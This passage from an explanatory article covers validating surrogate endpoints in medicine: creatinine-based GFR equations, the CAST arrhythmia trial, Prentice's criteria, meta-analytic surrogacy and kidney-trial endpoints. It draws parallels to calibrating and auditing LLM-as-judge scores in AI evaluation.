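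Researchers can adapt the EKFC equation to a new population without new measurements of GFR, because they can find the local Q, the healthy median for creatinine, from ordinary blood tests. Suppose healthy men in some country have a median of 0.80 mg/dL instead of 0.90. For the 60-year-old man with a creatinine of 1.5, the ratio of creatinine to Q rises from 1.67 to 1.88, and his estimated GFR falls from 49 to 43.

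Rescaling assumes that healthy people have the same GFR everywhere, and the Indian results cast some doubt on this. The EKFC equation gives a typical healthy 46-year-old a GFR of about 101, but the potential donors, whose average age was 46, had an average measured GFR of 79.5. A local Q would not correct this difference. The data used to develop the creatinine version also included no Black patients, according to *GFR Evaluation Among Patients with Cancer*.

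The remaining option is to switch to another marker, which avoids having to find out why creatinine differs between groups. *Cystatin C–Based Equation to Estimate GFR*, by Pottel, Björk and colleagues, presents a version of the EKFC equation that uses cystatin C and needs neither race nor sex. It was more accurate than commonly used equations in cohorts from Europe, the United States and Africa. However, cystatin C is more expensive to measure than creatinine, and estimates based on it have their own errors.

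### What counts as a population in AI

When evaluators calibrate an AI judge, each answer it scores corresponds to a patient. They might compare the judge's scores with expert grades on one model's answers and work out how to convert the scores into grades. The population is then that model's answers to a particular kind of prompt in a particular language. Answers from a different model family would be a new population, and answers from the next generation of the same model, or from the same model with a different system prompt, might be too.

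The relation between scores and quality can change even when the questions stay the same. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, point out that judges often reward long and elaborate answers regardless of quality. If a new model writes longer answers, its scores may rise even though users find the answers no better. Judges may also favour their own work. In one of the paper's tests, GPT-4o-mini graded code it had written itself, and its calibrated scores were too high by an average of 0.065 on a 0-to-1 scale.

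Evaluators could add a correction for each model family, but it would have the same statistical weakness as the race term, because the family name would stand in for an unknown cause that the next generation might not share. Answer length is a better basis because a program can count the words in each answer. Kidney researchers wanted to replace race with muscle mass, but muscle mass explained too little of the difference.

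### Auditing an AI judge

Landesberg and Narayan propose checking a calibration on every new system instead of assuming that it still holds. Their method has these steps:

1. A cheap judge scores every answer from a base system and from each new system.
2. A costly grader labels a small random sample of the base system's answers.
3. A regression finds the curve that best predicts the costly label from the cheap score, on the condition that the curve never falls as the score rises. A fuller version also takes account of answer length.
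4. Evaluators apply the curve to all of a new system's scores. The average prediction is their estimate of its quality.
5. The costly grader labels about 50 to 200 of the new system's answers. For each one, evaluators subtract the predicted label from the actual label to get the residual.
6. If the mean residual is compatible with zero, they keep the calibration. If not, they recalibrate with labels from the new system or decline to report a quality level for it.

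Suppose the curve predicts an average of 0.78 for 100 of a new system's answers, and the costly labels average 0.70. The mean residual is −0.08. If individual residuals have a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error is 0.02, so the shift is four standard errors from zero and the calibration fails. An audit of this size would miss a true shift of −0.03 about two-thirds of the time. Passing the audit therefore rules out large errors, but the remaining error may be larger than the difference between two competing models.

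The main experiment used 4,961 English prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people talk to anonymous models. Five systems answered them: a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the same model with a different random seed, the same model with a changed instruction, a larger Llama model, and a system set up to give confusing, low-quality answers. GPT-4.1 nano was the cheap judge, and GPT-5 supplied the costly labels at about 16 times the price.

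When Landesberg and Narayan treated the raw judge scores as if they were the costly labels, their 95% confidence intervals contained the true value in none of 50 repetitions. The typical error was about 0.08, but the intervals extended less than 0.01 on either side of the estimate. A larger sample of judge scores would have narrowed the intervals without making them more correct. When they calibrated the scores and allowed for uncertainty in the fitted curve, the intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. These figures exclude the deliberately bad system.

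Calibration mattered less for ranking. Raw scores put 90.9% of pairs of systems in the right order, compared with 94.4% for calibrated scores that adjusted for length. Four of the ten pairs included the deliberately bad system, which should be easy to place last. An evaluator who only wants to choose between systems may lose little by using raw scores, as long as the judge's bias is similar for each system.

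In the audit, the calibration passed for the three ordinary new systems and failed for the bad one, whose answers the cheap judge had scored far too high (mean residual −0.31). The audit can therefore catch a gross failure, although a shift that large is easy to detect. The three systems that passed were all Llama models, as was the base system, so the result provides little evidence about whether the calibration would hold for another model family or language.

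Errors can also cancel and leave a mean residual of zero, as they did with the EKFC cystatin C equation in India. A judge might overrate a system's weak answers and underrate its strong ones. Landesberg and Narayan suggest dividing the answers into ten groups by score and checking the residuals in each, which requires more labels.

The make-up of the calibration sample matters for judges, as it does for kidney equations. In another experiment, a judge compared pairs of answers, and the first answer was better in about 51% of the test pairs. When Landesberg and Narayan calibrated on a sample where that share was 30%, their estimate for the test pairs was 0.14 too low. With a share of 70%, it was 0.14 too high. An older method, which corrects for the judge's rates of false positives and false negatives, stayed within 0.007 of the true value on average. But when the two samples matched, its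 typical error was 0.032, compared with 0.009 for their method.

The greatest limitation of the main experiment is that the costly labels came from GPT-5, not people. The experiment shows that a cheap model's scores can predict an expensive model's. If GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 nano both overrate long answers, the audit will still pass. A smaller experiment on programming problems partly avoids this problem, because automated tests determined whether the code worked. There, calibration reduced the typical error by 32% to 84% for systems that passed the audit, when at least 10% of the answers had labels. For open-ended answers, Landesberg and Narayan expect users of the method to take labels from human graders or from later results such as user satisfaction. Human grades would probably vary more than GPT-5's, so with the same number of labels the audit would detect only larger shifts.

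## When a change in a proxy can stand for a change in an outcome

Even a well-calibrated proxy can mislead about whether a treatment helps patients, and the best-known example comes from heart medicine.

### The CAST trial

Many people who survive a heart attack have premature beats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers, and these survivors are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress the beats, and the FDA approved both for that reason (Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues, 2000, *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*). Nobody had shown that suppressing the beats saved lives, so in 1987 researchers began the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) to find out.

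Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* describes a double-blind trial at 27 centres in heart attack survivors who had at least six premature beats an hour and few or no symptoms. Before randomisation, doctors openly tried encainide, flecainide or moricizine to find a drug that suppressed each patient's premature beats. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 1,727 of the 2,309 patients who entered this phase responded. Only those who responded went on to the randomised comparison of active drug with placebo, so a failure to suppress the beats could not easily explain a poor result.

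After an average of ten months, the results for encainide and flecainide were:

| | Drug (730 patients) | Placebo (725 patients) | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) | 2.5 (1.6 to 4.5) |
| Deaths from arrhythmia and nonfatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) | 3.6 (1.7 to 8.5) |

The investigators stopped giving both drugs in April 1989. Journal Watch (1991) gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. The drugs had increased deaths from arrhythmia, which doctors had hoped they would prevent. The trial continued with moricizine as CAST-II, and *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) reports that the investigators changed its protocol to enrol patients at higher risk of serious arrhythmias.

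*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have since applied the result too widely, extending it from heart attack survivors to people with quite different heart conditions without direct evidence. The trial's investigators had written that they did not know whether the result applied to other patients.

### The surrogate paradox

Statisticians call this pattern the surrogate paradox. A treatment improves a proxy that correlates with good outcomes but makes the outcome itself worse. This can happen in ordinary circumstances, as an invented example shows. Of 100 untreated patients, 50 have a suppressed rhythm (few premature beats), and 10% of them die. Of the other 50, 20% die. A new drug suppresses the rhythm in 90 of 100 patients, but its toxicity kills 8 who would otherwise have lived.

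| Group of 100 | Deaths, rhythm suppressed | Deaths, rhythm not suppressed | Toxic deaths | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 5 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 0 | 15 |
| Treated, as predicted from rhythm | 9 of 90 | 2 of 10 | 0 | 11 |
| Treated, actual result | 9 of 90 | 2 of 10 | 8 | 19 |

The drug leads to four more deaths, not the four fewer that the proxy predicts. If the toxic deaths are spread evenly, 18% of treated patients with a suppressed rhythm die, compared with 28% of those without one. Patients with a suppressed rhythm therefore do better whether or not they take the drug, and a doctor who looked only at that correlation would see no sign of harm.

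The example also shows why researchers want to use proxies. A trial needs about 20 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change in rhythm from 50% to 90%. It needs about 1,400 in each group to have the same chance of detecting the rise in deaths from 15% to 19%.

### Prentice's criteria

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict definition. A proxy deserves the name of surrogate only if a test of whether the treatment affects the proxy is also a valid test of whether it affects the outcome. Let Z be the treatment, S the surrogate and T the true outcome, and let f(T | S) be the distribution of outcomes among patients with a given value of S. Statisticians usually state his criteria as four conditions:

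1. f(S | Z) ≠ f(S). The treatment changes the surrogate.
2. f(T | Z) ≠ f(T). The treatment changes the outcome.
3. f(T | S) ≠ f(T). The surrogate is associated with the outcome.
4. f(T | S, Z) = f(T | S). Among patients with the same value of the surrogate, the outcome does not depend on the treatment.

The last condition matters most. If it holds, the treatment can change the outcome only by changing how many patients have each value of the surrogate. Without its toxicity, the invented drug would meet this condition, because 10% of patients with a suppressed rhythm would die in each group. The toxicity raises that figure to 18% in the treated group, so the condition fails.

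Meeting all four conditions does not always guarantee what the definition requires. Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, prove that it does when the surrogate and the outcome each have two values, but give a counterexample with a three-valued surrogate. In their artificial data, the outcome occurs in 20%, 50% and 80% of patients in the three categories, with or without treatment. The treatment moves 200 of 500 patients out of the middle category, half of them to each extreme. This changes the surrogate a great deal, but the outcome still occurs in 56% of patients because the effects of the two shifts cancel out. Prentice had anticipated such cancellation and excluded it with an extra assumption.

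Prentice's definition also makes surrogacy depend on which treatments are being compared. Blood pressure might be a surrogate for heart disease in a trial of blood pressure drugs, but probably not in a trial of cholesterol drugs. He was "somewhat pessimistic" about surrogacy. In the Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial, the intervention reduced blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol, but the researchers did not find the difference in heart disease deaths that they had expected.

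### Why the fourth condition is hard to verify

To check the fourth condition, researchers usually adjust for the surrogate and test whether any effect of treatment remains. A clear remaining effect counts against the surrogate. But if they find none, the trial may have been too small to detect it.

Buyse and Molenberghs illustrate this with a trial of interferon-alpha in 190 patients with macular degeneration, a disease that gradually destroys sight. They asked whether losing two lines on a reading chart by six months could stand in for losing three lines by one year. The drug was harmful. By one year, 54% of treated patients had lost three lines, against 38% on placebo, an odds ratio of 1.93. After adjustment for vision at six months, the odds ratio fell to 1.44 and was no longer statistically significant (P = 0.34), so the surrogate passed the usual test. But the best estimate was that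 more than half of the drug's effect remained after the adjustment, measured on the logarithmic scale that such models use.

A larger trial would reduce this uncertainty but not remove the problem of common causes. Randomisation makes the treated and untreated groups comparable as wholes, but treated patients with a suppressed rhythm may still differ from untreated patients with a suppressed rhythm, because the treatment affects whose rhythm is suppressed.

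Suppose that premature beats are only a sign of heart damage. In an untreated group of 100 patients, the 50 with a suppressed rhythm have sound hearts and a 10% risk of death. The other 50 have damaged hearts and a 20% risk, whatever their rhythm. In an otherwise identical group, a drug suppresses the beats in 40 of the patients with damaged hearts but changes nobody's risk. The treated patients with a suppressed rhythm then include those 40, so 13 of 90 die, or 14%, compared with 10% of the untreated patients with a suppressed rhythm. Adjusting for rhythm would therefore wrongly suggest that the drug raises the risk of death.

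Common causes can also make a useless surrogate pass. If the drug also prevented blood clots, and this cut the risk of those 40 patients to 10%, the two groups would have the same death rate at each rhythm. All four conditions would hold even though suppressing the beats had saved nobody. A later drug that had the same effect on rhythm but did not prevent clots would save nobody either. *Surrogacy Validation for Time-to-Event Outcomes with Illness-Death Frailty Models* (2022) describes Prentice's measures as "only correlative" for this kind of reason.

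### The proportion explained

Since nobody can prove that the remaining effect is exactly zero, Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*, proposed estimating how much of the effect the surrogate accounts for:

proportion explained = 1 − (effect after adjusting for the surrogate) / (effect before adjusting)

Freedman and colleagues applied it to a trial of cholestyramine, a cholesterol-lowering drug, in 3,806 middle-aged men. On the log-odds scale, the drug's effect on coronary heart disease was −0.261 before adjustment for cholesterol and −0.131 after it, so cholesterol explained about 50% of the effect. The 95% confidence interval ran from 7% to 591%, which they acknowledged was too wide to be useful. They calculated that for a reasonably informative result, the unadjusted effect should be at least four times its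 standard error, but in this trial it was only about twice. A trial that met their standard would already have shown convincingly that the drug worked, so researchers would have had little need for a surrogate.

An upper limit of 591% also shows that the measure is not really a proportion. If the invented heart drug caused two toxic deaths instead of eight, 13 treated patients would die, two fewer than without treatment. But among patients with the same heart rhythm, the drug would add two deaths per 100. The proportion explained would then be 1 − (2 / −2), or 200%. With eight toxic deaths it is 1 − (8 / 4), or −100%, and with four the formula divides by zero. Using real data from two large ovarian cancer trials, Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues calculated that the time until the cancer progressed explained 134% of the treatment's effect on survival.

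Buyse and Molenberghs had already proposed splitting the measure into two parts: the relative effect, which is the treatment's effect on the outcome divided by its effect on the surrogate, and the association between surrogate and outcome among patients on the same treatment. The separate figures are easier to interpret, but the relative effect still comes from a single trial. Using it to predict a different drug's benefit assumes that the ratio between the two effects is the same for both drugs.

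### Pathways that a proxy misses

The biostatisticians Thomas Fleming and David DeMets approached the problem from biology in *Surrogate end points in clinical trials* (1996). They described several ways in which a proxy can correlate with the outcome and still fail as a surrogate:

| Causal arrangement | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| The disease causes both the proxy and the outcome, but the proxy does not cause the outcome | Improving the proxy does not help patients |
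| The disease does harm by several routes, and the treatment blocks only the one that involves the proxy | The benefit is smaller than the proxy suggests |
| The treatment works by a route that does not involve the proxy | The proxy fails to show a real benefit |
| The treatment has effects unrelated to the disease process | The proxy does not register the resulting harm or benefit |

CAST probably belongs in the last row, with the high-dose Epogen trial that Fleming presented to the Institute of Medicine, although the CAST investigators did not know how the drugs had caused the deaths. Other treatments have helped patients without measurably changing the presumed surrogate, as *The Meta-analytic Framework for the Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* notes (Molenberghs, Burzykowski and colleagues, 2008).

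A proxy on the causal path to the outcome is therefore a better candidate than one that only correlates with it, but being on that path is not enough. Any new treatment may have side effects that earlier ones did not, and a surrogate measured early in a trial cannot reflect side effects that act elsewhere in the body.

### Conditions that rule out the paradox

Hua Chen, Zhi Geng and Jinzhu Jia, who described the surrogate paradox in 2007, showed that it can arise even when the treatment affects the outcome only through the proxy. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) reports that several well-known criteria fail to rule out the paradox, including one that requires the treatment to act only through the proxy.

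Suppose 90 patients have robust hearts and 10 have fragile ones. Suppressing an abnormal rhythm lowers the risk of death from 12.5% to 10% for robust patients and from 50% to 10% for fragile patients. A drug suppresses the rhythm in 40 more of the robust patients, which prevents one death. In all 10 fragile patients, the rhythm was already suppressed, but the drug brings it back, which causes four deaths. Although suppression benefits every patient and the drug has no other effects, on balance 30 more patients have a suppressed rhythm and three more die.

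To exclude such cases, Chen, Geng and Jia require more than the absence of other routes. Within every group of patients who share the same common causes of proxy and outcome, such as the fragile patients here, the treatment must not worsen the proxy, and a better proxy must not lead to a worse outcome. Tyler VanderWeele relaxed the ban on other routes in 2013. Let U stand for all the common causes, and let higher values of S and T be better. His conditions are:

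- For every value of U, the treatment makes high values of S at least as likely as they are without it.
- For every value of U, the average of T does not fall when S rises, and does not fall when patients with the same S receive the treatment.

*On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) describes these conditions as more general than those of Chen, Geng and Jia, because these conditions allow the treatment to help in ways unrelated to the proxy. To see why they work, we can imagine giving the treatment while holding each patient's proxy fixed. The average outcome cannot get worse, by the second condition. If we then let the proxy respond to the treatment, it shifts towards better values, and the average outcome again cannot get worse. Since this is true at every value of U, the average outcome over all patients cannot get worse.

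The invented toxic drug violates the second condition because it causes more deaths among patients with the same heart rhythm. Researchers cannot rule out such toxicity before they have data on outcomes. They also cannot check that the conditions hold at every value of U unless they have measured all the common causes, so the case for a new drug has to rest partly on knowledge of how it works. The conditions guarantee only the direction of the average effect, so a treatment could satisfy them and still prevent almost no deaths.

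### Evidence from many trials

Another approach is to look at what happened when earlier treatments changed the proxy. Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues estimate two numbers in each trial, the effect on the surrogate (α) and the effect on the outcome (β). They then fit a line across trials:

β = λ₀ + λ₁ × α + error

The trial-level R² is the share of the variation in β that the line accounts for. A value of 1 means anyone who knows a treatment's effect on the surrogate can calculate its effect on the outcome, and 0 means the line doesn't help predict the effect on the outcome. Researchers have used the same regression for kidney drugs, and Schultzberg uses it for changes to AI products.

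In advanced ovarian cancer, Buyse and colleagues pooled four trials with 1,194 patients. Four trials are too few for a regression, so they treated each hospital in the two larger trials as a separate trial, which gave 50 points. The R² was about 0.94, and they concluded that time to progression could stand in for survival. They divided the macular degeneration trial into 36 centres and found an R² of 0.69, and they judged vision at six months a poor surrogate for vision at one year.

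Splitting trials into centres can make a treatment's effects on the surrogate and the outcome look more closely related than they are. If a centre has only ten patients, chance may put the healthier ones in the treated group, which improves both the surrogate and the outcome there. All the centres in a trial also test the same treatment, so they provide little evidence about other drugs. The choice of unit can change the result. For five schizophrenia trials, Molenberghs and colleagues consistently obtained a higher R² using the trials as units than using the 176 doctors who had treated the patients. Neither choice was ideal, since five points are very few and some of the doctors had treated only two patients.

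### The surrogate threshold effect

Even with a high R², a prediction may be too uncertain to be useful. When Buyse and colleagues predicted survival effects for six of the ovarian cancer centres and the two smaller trials, none of the predicted effects differed significantly from zero. The predictions were uncertain partly because the samples were small, which R² does not reflect.

A surrogate threshold effect, a measure that Burzykowski and Buyse (2006) introduced in *Surrogate threshold effect*, expresses the result in a form that a trial designer can use. It is the smallest effect on the surrogate that gives stated confidence, usually 95%, of a real effect on the outcome. Eight invented trials of blood pressure drugs show how to derive it:

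| Trial | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in blood pressure (mmHg) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Strokes prevented per 1,000 patients | 2 | 1 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 12 | 11 | 16 |

The best line is: strokes prevented = 2 × fall − 1. Its R² is 0.93, and the trials scatter around it with a standard deviation (s) of 1.41. For a new drug that lowers blood pressure by α, the 95% prediction interval is:

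(2α − 1) ± 2.45 × s × √(1 + 1/8 + (α − 4.5)² / 42)

The multiplier 2.45 is standard for a line fitted to eight points. The terms under the square root allow for scatter between trials and uncertainty about the line. That uncertainty grows with distance from the average fall of 4.5, and 42 measures the spread of the eight falls.

A drug that lowers blood pressure by 4 mmHg should prevent 7 strokes per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 3.3 to 10.7. For a fall of 2 mmHg, the prediction is 3 and the interval runs from −0.9 to 6.9, so the drug might do nothing or even cause strokes. The lower limit reaches zero at a fall of 2.4 mmHg, which is called the surrogate threshold effect. By the same method, confidence of preventing at least five strokes per 1,000 requires a fall of 4.8 mmHg.

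If the scatter around the line were twice as large, R² would still be 0.78, but the threshold would rise from 2.4 to 4.2 mmHg, and only four of the eight drugs would exceed it. The calculation also assumes that the new trial measures the fall in blood pressure exactly. In practice, trials measure it with some error, so the whole confidence interval for the fall should lie above the threshold. A fall of 4 mmHg would pass the original threshold of 2.4 if its interval ran from 3 to 5, but not if it ran from 1 to 7.

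### Surrogacy in individuals and across trials

Surrogacy can hold at the individual level, the trial level, or both. Individual-level surrogacy means that, within a trial, the outcome depends on treatment only through the proxy measured on the same individual, as in Prentice's fourth condition. Trial-level surrogacy means that, across many trials, treatment effects on the proxy predict treatment effects on the outcome.

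In the three invented trials below, each group has 100 patients, and 50 of the untreated patients have a suppressed rhythm. Within each trial, a patient's risk depends only on rhythm, so individual-level surrogacy is perfect. But the trials enrolled different kinds of patients, and an unsuppressed rhythm is more dangerous for some kinds than for others.

| Trial | Extra patients with suppressed rhythm | Risk of death if suppressed / not suppressed | Deaths, untreated / treated | Deaths prevented |
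|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 10% / 30% | 20 / 16 | 4 |
| B | 30 | 10% / 40% | 25 / 16 | 9 |
| C | 40 | 10% / 20% | 15 / 11 | 4 |

The drug in trial C affected rhythm twice as much as the drug in trial A but prevented the same number of deaths. Across the three trials, the R² between the effect on rhythm and the number of deaths prevented is zero.

For the reverse case, suppose three related drugs, all tested in the population of trial C, suppress the rhythm in 20, 30 and 40 extra patients, which prevents 2, 3 and 4 deaths. The drugs that act more strongly on rhythm also prevent more clots, and this prevents another 2, 3 and 4 deaths. The totals of 4, 6 and 8 lie exactly on a line, so R² is 1. But treated patients do better than untreated patients with the same rhythm, so individual-level surrogacy fails. A trial designer could still use rhythm to predict the benefit of a fourth drug of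 this kind.

Buyse and colleagues measure the individual level more loosely, by the squared correlation between surrogate and outcome after removing the effects of treatment and trial. In ovarian cancer it was 0.89, close to the trial-level figure. But it can be low even when trial-level R² is high. A brief heart recording may vary too much to predict one patient's outcome, while the average over thousands of patients still shows accurately how much a drug has changed the rhythm.

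Trial-level evidence is more directly relevant to a decision about a new drug, but it assumes that the drug resembles the ones that supplied the data. If a fourth heart drug had no effect on clots, the line from the other three would predict twice its real benefit. *A Bayesian hierarchical meta-analytic method for modelling surrogate relationships* (2019) partly addresses this problem by letting each class of treatment have its own relationship while using information from the other classes. That helps if the new drug belongs to a class with past trials, but Buyse and Molenberghs warn that even a formally validated surrogate is open to question for a drug with a new mode of action.

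Deciding how much evidence is enough still takes judgement. Buyse and colleagues call a surrogate valid when both R² values are "sufficiently close to one", without giving a number, and Molenberghs and colleagues prefer clinical judgement to a fixed cutoff. The method has already played a part in drug approval for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. But according to *Evaluation of Individual and Trial Level Association Metrics* (2026), no official guideline specifies how much statistical evidence a surrogate needs or which methods to use to validate it.

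## Filtration slope and albuminuria as endpoints in kidney trials

Chronic kidney disease often takes ten years or more to reach kidney failure. A trial that counts dialysis and transplants must therefore run for a long time or enrol only patients who are already very ill. Researchers have looked for endpoints that change sooner, and the two leading candidates are GFR slope, the average yearly change in eGFR, and albuminuria, the leakage of the protein albumin into the urine.

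The largest test of GFR slope, *A meta-analysis of GFR slope as a surrogate endpoint for kidney failure* (Inker, Collier and colleagues, 2023), applied the trial-level regression that statisticians developed for cancer and eye disease. It pooled patient data from 66 randomised studies with 186,312 participants and 17 interventions. The participants had diabetes, glomerular disease, cardiovascular disease, or kidney disease of another or unspecified cause. For each study, it estimated the treatment's effect on GFR slope and on a clinical endpoint. Patients reached the endpoint if they started long-term dialysis, received a transplant, had a sustained GFR below 15, or had a doubling of creatinine. Over a median follow-up of 35 months, 11,396 participants (6.1%) reached it.

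### Total slope and chronic slope

Many kidney drugs change filtration soon after a patient starts taking them, and this acute effect can differ from the drug's effect over the following years. In most of the 66 studies that had an acute effect, filtration fell. Total slope is measured from the start of treatment to three years and includes the acute effect, while chronic slope is measured from month three and excludes it.

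Three invented drugs show how much the choice matters. Without treatment, patients lose 4 mL/min/1.73 m² a year.

| | Immediate change | Yearly loss afterwards | Benefit on total slope, per year | Benefit on chronic slope, per year | Total loss after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No drug | 0 | 4 | – | – | 40 |
| Drug A | −2 | 3 | 0.33 | 1 | 32 |
| Drug B | +3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 37 |
| Drug C | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 30 |

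Drugs B and C look identical on three-year total slope, although only C slows the disease. Drug A looks worse than B after three years but is clearly better after ten. The trial data favoured total slope, even though these comparisons seem to favour chronic slope.

| Result (95% credible interval) | Total slope | Chronic slope |
|---|---|---|
| R², main clinical endpoint | 0.97 (0.82–1.00) | 0.55 (0.25–0.77) |
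| R², endpoint without doubling of creatinine | 0.92 (0.56–0.99) | 0.73 (0.12–0.98) |
| R², main endpoint, earlier and narrower set of trials | 0.97 (0.78–1.00) | 0.96 (0.63–1.00) |
| Range of hazard ratios predicted from a benefit of 0.75 a year | 0.60–0.89 | 0.51–1.18 |
| Benefit needed for 97.5% confidence of a clinical benefit | 0.44 a year | 1.26 a year |

The last two rows apply to a future trial with 1,600 patients. A hazard ratio compares the rates at which treated and untreated patients reach the endpoint, so a value below 1 favours the drug. For total slope, the fitted line is:

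log(hazard ratio) = −0.04 − 0.35 × (benefit on slope)

Each additional benefit of 0.75 a year multiplies the hazard by e^(−0.35 × 0.75), or 0.77, a reduction of about 23%. The intercept of −0.04 is close to zero, so a drug with no effect on total slope should have little effect on the clinical endpoint. Inker and colleagues predict a hazard ratio of 0.80 for a drug with a benefit of 0.5 a year and 0.68 for one with a benefit of 1.

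They also checked the model by leaving out each study in turn and predicting its result from the others. Nine of the 66 results fell outside the 90% prediction intervals, where about seven would be expected by chance. The relation between total slope and the clinical endpoint looked similar in all four disease groups, and in studies of patients with better and worse kidney function.

Slope is a weaker surrogate in shorter trials. For total slope over two years, R² was 0.87, and the regression line predicted a hazard about 10% lower even for a drug with no effect on slope. The acute fall in filtration rate probably explains this, because it makes up more of a two-year change and hides some of the later benefit.

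### When the proxy and the outcome share a measurement

The R² of 0.97 may be so high partly because creatinine appears on both sides of the regression. Researchers calculate GFR slope from creatinine, and the clinical endpoint includes a doubling of creatinine, equivalent to a 57% fall in eGFR. Tufts Medicine's *Surrogate Endpoints*, a page from the group behind the CKD-EPI equations, describes doubling of creatinine as itself a surrogate that US and European regulators accept. The analysis therefore partly validates one surrogate against another.

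Random error is the easier part of the problem. If a patient's last creatinine reading is too high by chance, it makes the slope steeper and may also count as a doubling of creatinine. The regression model adjusts for this shared error, so its R² describes the relation between the true effects rather than between the noisy estimates.

The adjustment cannot correct for a drug that changes creatinine without changing filtration. If a drug makes patients lose muscle and their creatinine readings fall by 10%, their eGFR rises by about 13%. A patient who began at 1.5 mg/dL would also have to lose 55% of his clearance, instead of 50%, before his reading reached 3.0. The drug would improve both the slope and the clinical endpoint without helping the kidneys. An AI evaluation has the same weakness if one model grades both a quick test and the longer task used to validate that test, because any bias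 in the grader affects both results.

Inker and colleagues repeated the analysis without doubling of creatinine, counting only dialysis, transplants and a sustained GFR below 15. R² for total slope was still 0.92, but the credible interval ran from 0.56 to 0.99, because fewer patients reached this endpoint. The endpoint still depends partly on creatinine, because doctors use creatinine to estimate GFR and to help decide when to start dialysis.

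Removing the doubling of creatinine from the main endpoint also narrowed the gap between the two slopes, as R² fell slightly for total slope and rose from 0.55 to 0.73 for chronic slope. Inker and colleagues suggest that the acute effect may be correlated with part of the main endpoint. A drug that immediately lowers filtration also raises creatinine, which brings patients closer to a doubling. Total slope includes this acute effect, while chronic slope excludes it. Some of total slope's advantage may therefore come from sharing a measurement with the endpoint, although the intervals are too wide to be sure.

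Chronic slope shows that a strong validation result may not hold when new kinds of treatments and patients are added. In the team's earlier analysis of 47 treatment comparisons, its R² was 0.96, almost the same as for total slope. R² fell to 0.55 after the team added 19 trials, which covered seven kinds of treatment missing from the first set and included more participants with heart disease and fairly healthy kidneys. The two credible intervals overlap, so the first figure may have been too high by chance. The heart disease trials explain little of the drop, since leaving them out raised R² only to 0.62. Anyone who had adopted chronic slope because of the first analysis would have trusted it too much for the newer drugs.

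Total slope passed the same test, but only for outcomes during the trials, which lasted about three years on average. The trials were too short to show whether it also predicts who will need dialysis after ten years, when the ranking of drugs A and B would have reversed. Inker and colleagues warn against applying their results to drugs with unusually large acute effects. For a drug that raises GFR at first, they consider chronic slope the more cautious choice if researchers doubt that the rise protects the kidneys.

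### Albuminuria

Albuminuria can respond to treatment within months, much sooner than GFR slope. It also plausibly contributes to kidney decline, because albumin that leaks through damaged glomeruli inflames and scars the tubules. Laboratories usually report it as the ratio of albumin to creatinine in a urine sample, which corrects for how dilute the urine is.

Heerspink, Collier and colleagues (2025), in *A meta-analysis of albuminuria as a surrogate endpoint for kidney failure*, used 48 trials with 85,681 participants to compare each treatment's effect on albuminuria at six months with its effect on kidney failure or doubling of creatinine. Each 30% reduction in albuminuria, relative to the control group, was associated with a 19% lower hazard of those outcomes on average (95% credible interval 5% to 30%). The R² for the relationship between the two effects was 0.66, with an interval from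 0.06 to 0.98.

The average relation is therefore fairly secure, since even the low end of its interval indicates some benefit. We know almost nothing about how well albuminuria predicts the effect of any particular drug, because the R² could be as low as 0.06, which would make it nearly useless, or as high as 0.98, which would make it nearly perfect. There was no clear evidence that the relation varied with the cause of kidney disease.

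The share of a drug's benefit that albuminuria captures seems to vary with the type of drug. Matyjek and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Validation of albuminuria as a surrogate endpoint in chronic kidney disease*, report that the fall in albuminuria accounted for 82% of the benefit of drugs that block the renin–angiotensin system, a hormone system that controls blood pressure. The figure was 45% for SGLT2 inhibitors, a newer class of diabetes drug, and 41% for drugs that suppress the immune system. These shares are a form of the "proportion explained" and have all its difficulties, but the pattern makes sense. A trial that used only albuminuria to evaluate an SGLT2 inhibitor would probably miss much of the drug's benefit.

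Matyjek and Fernández-Fernández recommend a reduction in albuminuria of at least 30% as a practical target for early trials. They would use albuminuria as an endpoint only in patients who have it and for drugs that work by reducing it. They describe the relation as strongest in IgA nephropathy, in which an immune protein builds up in the glomeruli. But according to *Albuminuria or proteinuria in glomerular disease and CKD*, under 2% of the participants in the 48 trials had glomerular disease, so the case for using albuminuria in glomerular disease depends heavily on other evidence.

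*High-Impact Clinical Trials Yield Results That Could Improve Kidney Care* (2023), from the American Society of Nephrology, reports two trials that compared sparsentan with irbesartan, an older drug, in different glomerular diseases. Sparsentan reduced protein in the urine more in both trials, but the results for kidney function differed. In IgA nephropathy, patients on sparsentan also lost less kidney function over two years. In focal segmental glomerulosclerosis, which scars the glomeruli, more than twice as many patients on sparsentan had a complete remission of proteinuria, but the trial missed its GFR endpoint. Fewer patients on sparsentan reached end-stage disease, so the drug may still have helped.

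### Bardoxolone

Bardoxolone methyl resembles the invented drug B. It raises filtration soon after patients start taking it, as the TSUBAKI trial confirmed with inulin. It was still unclear whether this rise delays kidney failure.

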